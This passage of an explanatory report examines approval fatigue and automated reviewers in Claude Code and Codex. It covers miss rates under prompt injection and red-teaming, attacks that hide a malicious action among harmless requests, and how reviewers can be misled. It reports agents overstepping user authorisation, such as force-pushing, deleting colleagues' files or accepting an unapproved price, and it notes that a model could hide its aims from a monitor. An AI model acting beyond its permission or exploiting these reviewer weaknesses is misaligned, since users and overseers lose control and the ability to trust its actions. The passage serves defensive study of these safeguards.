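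The simulation applies this formula to 125 actions by coding agents. Software gives each action a risk score and asks the reviewer about those above a threshold. Dangerous actions can then get through in two ways, which the following sum adds up:

expected misses = G + Σ (1 − r(nᵢ))

G is the number of dangerous actions that the software allows without asking for approval. The sum covers the dangerous actions that do need approval, and nᵢ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled by the time action i arrives.

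If the software asks about all 125 actions, G is zero, but the reviewer's reliability is at its minimum of 20% for the last 60, and 57% of the dangerous actions get through. At the best threshold, the software asks about 80 actions (64%), and only 15 of those arrive after reliability has reached its minimum. Some dangerous actions now run without a request, but the reviewer catches enough of the others that the total share getting through falls to 42%. With a capacity of 50, the best policy is to ask about 72% of actions, which lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the software asks about everything.

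Each harmless request uses up attention that the reviewer might need for a dangerous one later. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, such an attack has a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions if the software requests approval for 88% of routine actions. If it requests approval for 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

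Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption, not a measurement of real people. The idea of a reviewer who tires comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also simulates its reviewers. The formula doesn't account for rest, so 60 requests in a week tire the simulated reviewer as much as 60 in an hour. The 125 actions are also unusual, because Turan chose many difficult ones and judged that two thirds needed a person's approval or should never run. A company therefore can't use the percentages to decide how many requests its staff should see.

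The formula's starting value is also far too high. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Two months later, Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, less than the 20% Turan assigns to a completely exhausted reviewer.

The argument still holds in a weaker form if real people catch 17% of dangerous commands at first and 5% later, because harmless requests do some damage as long as attention falls at all. But keeping every tester as attentive as those early in a session would have raised the catch rate by at most 12 percentage points, and most dangerous commands would still have gone through. Asking less often helps, but the remaining requests also have to get people's attention.

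Yan's experiment shows that fewer requests don't automatically get more careful answers. Some participants first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the agent should go ahead, ask or never do it. They then received about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked fewer of the unrequested actions than people who reviewed every action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two thirds of the actions they should have stopped. The experiment doesn't test fatigue, because 18 requests are few and this group saw only the actions it had set to "ask".

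### What this suggests for a queue of drafted emails

None of these studies had people review a long queue of emails that an agent had drafted in their name. Emails resemble plans in that they are in ordinary language, and users usually know the recipient and have a view on what to tell them. People may therefore object to a bad email more readily than to a bad command. But if an agent drafts dozens of emails a day, users will get frequent approval requests and most of the drafts will be fine, as with commands.

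The closest evidence comes from two of the 18 actions in Yan's study. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, only seven let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, while 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't asked for either action. People seem to stop a message that is obviously unwelcome and approve one that looks helpful. An email that promises a client a discount to settle a complaint could easily look helpful.

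Suppose a user has 60 drafts to review, 40 of them routine confirmations. The app could send those 40 without asking and leave the user with 20. In Turan's model with a capacity of 25, the user would then catch every serious mistake among the 20, compared with an average of 79% of them across the full queue of 60. But a bad draft that the app sorts as routine goes out without review. With these numbers, sorting catches more mistakes only if the app sorts fewer than about 21% of the bad drafts as routine.

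Anthropic's figures give nearly the same limit, even though its testers caught far less. They caught 17% early in a session and 13.6% overall, so sorting would help only if the app misplaced fewer than 20% of the bad drafts. Both calculations use figures from code rather than messages, and neither counts the time the user saves. Still, they suggest that imperfect sorting can help, but that an app that often mistakes a promise for a routine confirmation would do more harm than good.

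An app could also put drafts with attachments, new recipients or promises of money at the top of the queue, so that the user reads them before their attention falls. This is safer than sending the routine drafts automatically, because an email sorted wrongly still gets some review. Splitting the queue into two sittings might also help, although none of these experiments measured whether attention recovers after a break. A "Send all" button would not help attention, because it replaces 60 clicks with one but still leaves the user 60 emails to read.

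Strangers can also add to the queue when an agent handles email, which they mostly can't do when it runs shell commands. If an agent drafts a reply to every message, someone could send a company dozens of harmless questions, followed by one designed to draw out confidential information. The user would see the dangerous draft after approving all the harmless ones, as in Turan's simulated attack. An app can make this harder by drafting replies to unknown senders only when the user asks.

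Anthropic notes that its data covers only Claude Code, although Auto mode now also applies to email. The experiment gives some reason to think that people would have approved many bad emails anyway. But it doesn't show that the automated reviewer would catch 89% of them, because a command that deletes a database is easier to recognise than a sentence that gives away a client's plans.

Apps could also learn from a user's approvals which emails no longer need review. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals of messages to one person, an app could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a wish to stop being asked. The two ideas are compatible if the user has to confirm the rule and the app considers how the user reviewed the earlier messages. Forty approvals within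 two minutes are much weaker evidence that the user wants the next email sent unseen than ten replies to the same colleague that the user opened, read and sometimes corrected.

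## Automated reviewers in Codex and Claude Code

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an automated reviewer for people who were tired of approving commands but didn't want to turn off every check. Anthropic released Auto mode in March, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Auto mode was at first available only on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. It caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers, and it now also checks emails in most Claude apps.

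### From 10,000 actions to three questions

Auto-review changes only who answers Codex's approval requests; Codex keeps the same sandbox and needs approval for the same actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automated reviewer answers most requests that would otherwise wait for a person, including those to visit new websites, but requests to control desktop apps still go to the user.

Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore answered three requests instead of 720, though OpenAI cautions that the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox.

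OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 713 approvals or seven denials were correct. A user would discover a mistaken approval only by checking the work or suffering the consequences.

OpenAI uses a separate model, whose only job is to decide whether an action should run, because it optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval requests as obstacles. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) shows that the reviewer rates the action's risk and the user's authorisation separately. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high but the user has authorised it clearly enough.

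After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and, according to OpenAI, can still deny it.

### How Auto mode decides

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and commands the user has allowed through a narrow rule. These run immediately. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which also run without review because the developer can inspect and revert them later. The third covers everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and connector calls, which go to the automated reviewer.

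Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", so that the reviewer checks these commands too.

The reviewer works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let through some harmful actions that the filter had flagged, which raised the share of harmful actions missed on one test from 6.6% to 17%.

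Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. That may be reasonable for a coding agent that takes thousands of actions, but a company reviewing outgoing email might prefer to run only the fast filter and send whatever it flags to a person. Nobody has measured the filter's error rate on email, but if it were the same as in Claude Code, a user whose agent writes 50 harmless emails a day would receive about four unnecessary review requests.

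When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Auto mode pauses and the app shows approval requests again. Anthropic says Auto mode resumes if the user approves the next action. If the reviewer returns no usable answer, the action stays blocked.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so when a request is ambiguous, the reviewer may have to judge an action that Claude could have settled by asking the user.

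### What the reviewer gets to read

Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions, except for simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the reviewer judges the actions themselves. Otherwise, the agent might argue for a bad action, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved it.

Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's actions from what the reviewer sees, because planted instructions usually arrive in web pages and files. If the agent tries to follow an instruction in a file to send the user's passwords to a web address, the reviewer can still recognise that the user didn't ask for this, even though it never reads the file. A separate scanner checks incoming content and warns the agent about suspected prompt injection.

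Anthropic tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on a test of unauthorised actions when it also read the agent's explanations and results. A reviewer that read only the actions missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things users had plainly requested.

A reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't always check whether the agent chose the right target. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent searches a shared computer system for the closest match, the reviewer sees a job number but can't tell whether the job belongs to the user. It would have the same problem with an email address the agent found in a contact list.

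OpenAI gives its reviewer more information, typically including the agent's visible updates and tool results but not its hidden reasoning, and the reviewer can look up missing facts. This gives it a better chance of noticing that a job belongs to somebody else, but also exposes it to more text that might mislead it. In red-teaming, where people and AI systems try to defeat a safeguard, OpenAI found that Auto-review could be misled into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether the extra information caused this.

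The user's words can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent treats the first agent's instruction as its user's request, so even an unauthorised task would look authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts and reviews that agent's work when it finishes.

### Why the error rates don't compare

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their reviewers on overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. OpenAI reports a recall of 90.3% for Auto-review, which means it missed 9.7%. Anthropic reports that the first version of Auto mode missed 17%. These two figures alone are not enough to conclude that OpenAI's reviewer was nearly twice as good.

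| Reviewer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research | 12% missed before improvements, 7% after |
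| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% missed |

Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. OpenAI generated its cases artificially, and they may have been easier or harder. Anthropic's sample is also small. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

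OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection covers only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate rises to 9.8% when OpenAI also counts destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says many of those actions weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

The drop from 12% to 7% comes from a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve Auto mode, while Apollo kept others back for a second test. In that test, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. However, the overall 7% includes those studied attacks,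 so it may somewhat understate the miss rate. Anthropic also warns against treating it as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against the same prompt injection attacks. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in Auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no automated reviewer, so most of the difference comes from the agents' underlying models rather than the reviewers. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03% with full access, but that setting removes both the reviewer and the sandbox, so the comparison can't isolate Auto-review's effect. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

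Independent researchers found much higher error rates on a different kind of task. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents cancel computing jobs, restart services, and clean up old files and branches. Each task had a fixed list of things the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions outside those limits (54%) and blocked 37% of the permitted actions. Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84 actions outside the limits (93%) and blocked 10% of the permitted ones.

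Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so these percentages don't show which reviewer is better either. Neither reviewer blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones.

### Danger recognised, permission misjudged

In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it identified that a command would force-push, which means overwriting a project's shared history, but treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier as permission for the next one.

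Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A reviewer that accepts only exact permission would keep blocking work the user wants, while one that accepts general permission lets the agent decide what the user meant.

Claude Code's reviewer currently interprets permission strictly. Anthropic says the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The permission normally covers one action. If the user sets a limit such as "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks the action until the user lifts the limit, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. But the reviewer reads the limit from the conversation, so compaction can remove it, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction.

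In Yang's experiment, the user often hadn't said anything that showed whether an action was allowed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of projects, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned this limit. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Calling these the reviewer's errors is partly unfair, although a cautious reviewer could have refused to let the agent choose whose files to delete.

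Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the limits to each request and resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code and from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex. Wrong blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code and from 10% to 3% for Codex. The starting figures differ from the first run because the reviewers' decisions on the same action can vary. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with these statements, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

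Using a stronger model did not make up for a lack of clear limits. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of the 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any request that reached the reasoning stage and the app treated each refusal as a block. By contrast, OpenAI reports that in its own tests, more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions.

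Models can apply permissions well if somebody writes them down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewer set-ups on requests that are allowed only while the employee has the delegated power to make them. For example, an employee may issue a refund until the company withdraws that power. Two set-ups judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, which looks for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, because an unauthorised refund looks as harmless as an authorised one.

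In a larger test based on formal access rules, Jing and colleagues found that a second reviewer corrected one wrong approval but refused 171 legitimate requests.

Yang's statements came from the benchmark's answers, so they included everything that mattered. Real users can't foresee every limit, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that they rarely list what is forbidden. Even with more context, people and models can disagree about what a request covers. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a model judging agents' work agreed with a person in 97% of the cases the researchers checked, but it could treat background information as permission where the person read it more narrowly.

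### "Sort this out with the supplier"

Suppose a supplier raises the price of a yearly contract from $4,200 to $4,800 and asks the user's company to confirm. The user tells an agent to "sort this out with the supplier", and the agent writes an email accepting the new price. Did the user authorise the agent to accept?

The instruction clearly allows the agent to contact the supplier. Accepting would also end the discussion, so a generous reader could say the agent has sorted it out. But the user may have wanted the agent to object, ask for a discount or find out why the price had risen. The instruction is too general by Anthropic's standard for dangerous actions, because it mentions neither acceptance nor a price.

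| The user's words | Do they authorise accepting $4,800? |
|---|---|
| "Sort this out with the supplier" | No. They allow contact but don't mention a price |
| "Sort this out, but check with me before agreeing to anything" | No, and the reviewer has a clear limit to apply |
| "Settle it for anything up to $5,000" | Yes, though the user may have expected some bargaining first |
| "Accept their new price" | Yes, if $4,800 is the price the user had seen |

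Even the last instruction can go wrong if the supplier writes again and raises the figure to $5,400, because an email accepting $5,400 would still match the user's words. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive the supplier's emails, so it couldn't tell that the price had changed. Codex's reviewer might receive both emails but would still have to work out which one the user had read.

Claude Code's reviewer may not check what the user authorised, because it first compares an action with its rules for blocking and only then looks for exceptions and the user's consent. The default rules in Anthropic's documentation mostly concern destroyed data, exposed secrets and changes to shared systems. None mentions accepting a price or making a promise. Anthropic also says the reviewer blocks actions that go beyond the user's request. It might stop the email for that reason, but this is less certain than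 blocking a force-push, which the rules specifically mention.

Auto-review could let the email through for a similar reason. OpenAI designed it to stop data leaks, searches for passwords, weakened security and destructive actions. If it rated a polite acceptance as low risk, it could approve the email without strong evidence that the user wanted to accept.

Some users would want the email sent, as they might if an experienced assistant had written it. But an automated reviewer usually has only the conversation and lacks an assistant's knowledge of the budget and the supplier. Asking the user "Accept $4,800?" would take them a few seconds. The agent could also ask the supplier to explain the increase, which the original instruction covers.

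### Faults a reviewer could catch in a message

Neither company appears to have published error rates for reviewing emails or texts. OpenAI's tests of overeager actions cover unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, but the company reports no separate result for messages. Anthropic's results cover only Claude Code.

Yang's experiment comes closest, with 20 tasks in the workplace chat service Slack and 16 in banking, all with planted instructions. In these tasks, Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocked about 12% of permitted actions and Codex's about 0.7%. The tasks produced no figures for misses, so they don't show how often either reviewer would let a bad message through.

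The following assessment is therefore an inference from the companies' rules and from what each reviewer receives.

| Fault in the message | Could an automated reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|
| It contains a password or another secret | Probably. Both companies tell their reviewers to look for this |
| It reveals private details the user didn't approve for this recipient | Often. Claude Code has a rule for this, but the reviewer must recognise the details as sensitive |
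| It goes to an address the user never mentioned | Sometimes. The reviewer may not know whether the address belongs to a colleague or a stranger |
| It attaches raw data when the user asked for totals | Sometimes, if the reviewer receives both the instruction and the step that created the file |
| It states a wrong figure | Rarely, unless the reviewer receives the source |
| It makes an unwanted promise | Mainly when the user has set a limit |
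| Its tone is wrong for the recipient | Unlikely. Tone depends on the relationship, and neither company lists it as a reason to block |
| It conflicts with something only the user knows | No |

The automated reviewer might judge report.csv better than a person looking at a conventional approval request, because it would have the words "summary totals only" and might also have the script that copied the raw rows. But if the agent created the file in a way that didn't show where the rows came from, the reviewer would have little information beyond the file's name.

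The reviewer has no such advantage when judging a promise or an awkward tone. An email telling the supplier "we value this partnership and are happy to continue" contains no secret and goes to the right person, but the user may be the only one who knows that the company plans to change suppliers in January.

Jing's method would work for testing such messages. Researchers could submit the same email accepting $4,800 twice, once under a request that allows it and once under a request that doesn't, then count wrong approvals and wrong blocks. They could do the same with an email that discloses a client's address.

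### What users and administrators can still decide

Both companies warn against relying on automated review alone. Anthropic wrote in March that Auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't a security guarantee and can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because it could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

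Claude Code users can keep Auto mode for most work and add an "ask" rule for particular actions. The rule applies before the reviewer sees the action and always triggers an approval request. A "deny" rule blocks the action. Users can also give the reviewer limits in plain language, such as "never agree to a price", but the reviewer has to interpret them, so an "ask" rule on the sending function is more reliable.

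Anthropic says the automated reviewer in Claude Cowork doesn't screen connector functions the user has set to "Always allow" unless the connector's maker has marked them as destructive. If a user has set an email function to "Always allow", it may therefore send messages that neither a person nor the automated reviewer has checked.

Administrators can turn Auto mode off or require approval for particular connector functions, including Gmail's. They can also write rules for the reviewer, but these can't replace required approval because an employee's exception can override some of them. In Codex, companies can replace part of the reviewer's policy, and their version takes precedence over an employee's.

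Some enthusiastic users of Auto mode make an exception for messages. For the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health. He uses Auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own code but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* similarly recommends that staff and students manually approve actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message.
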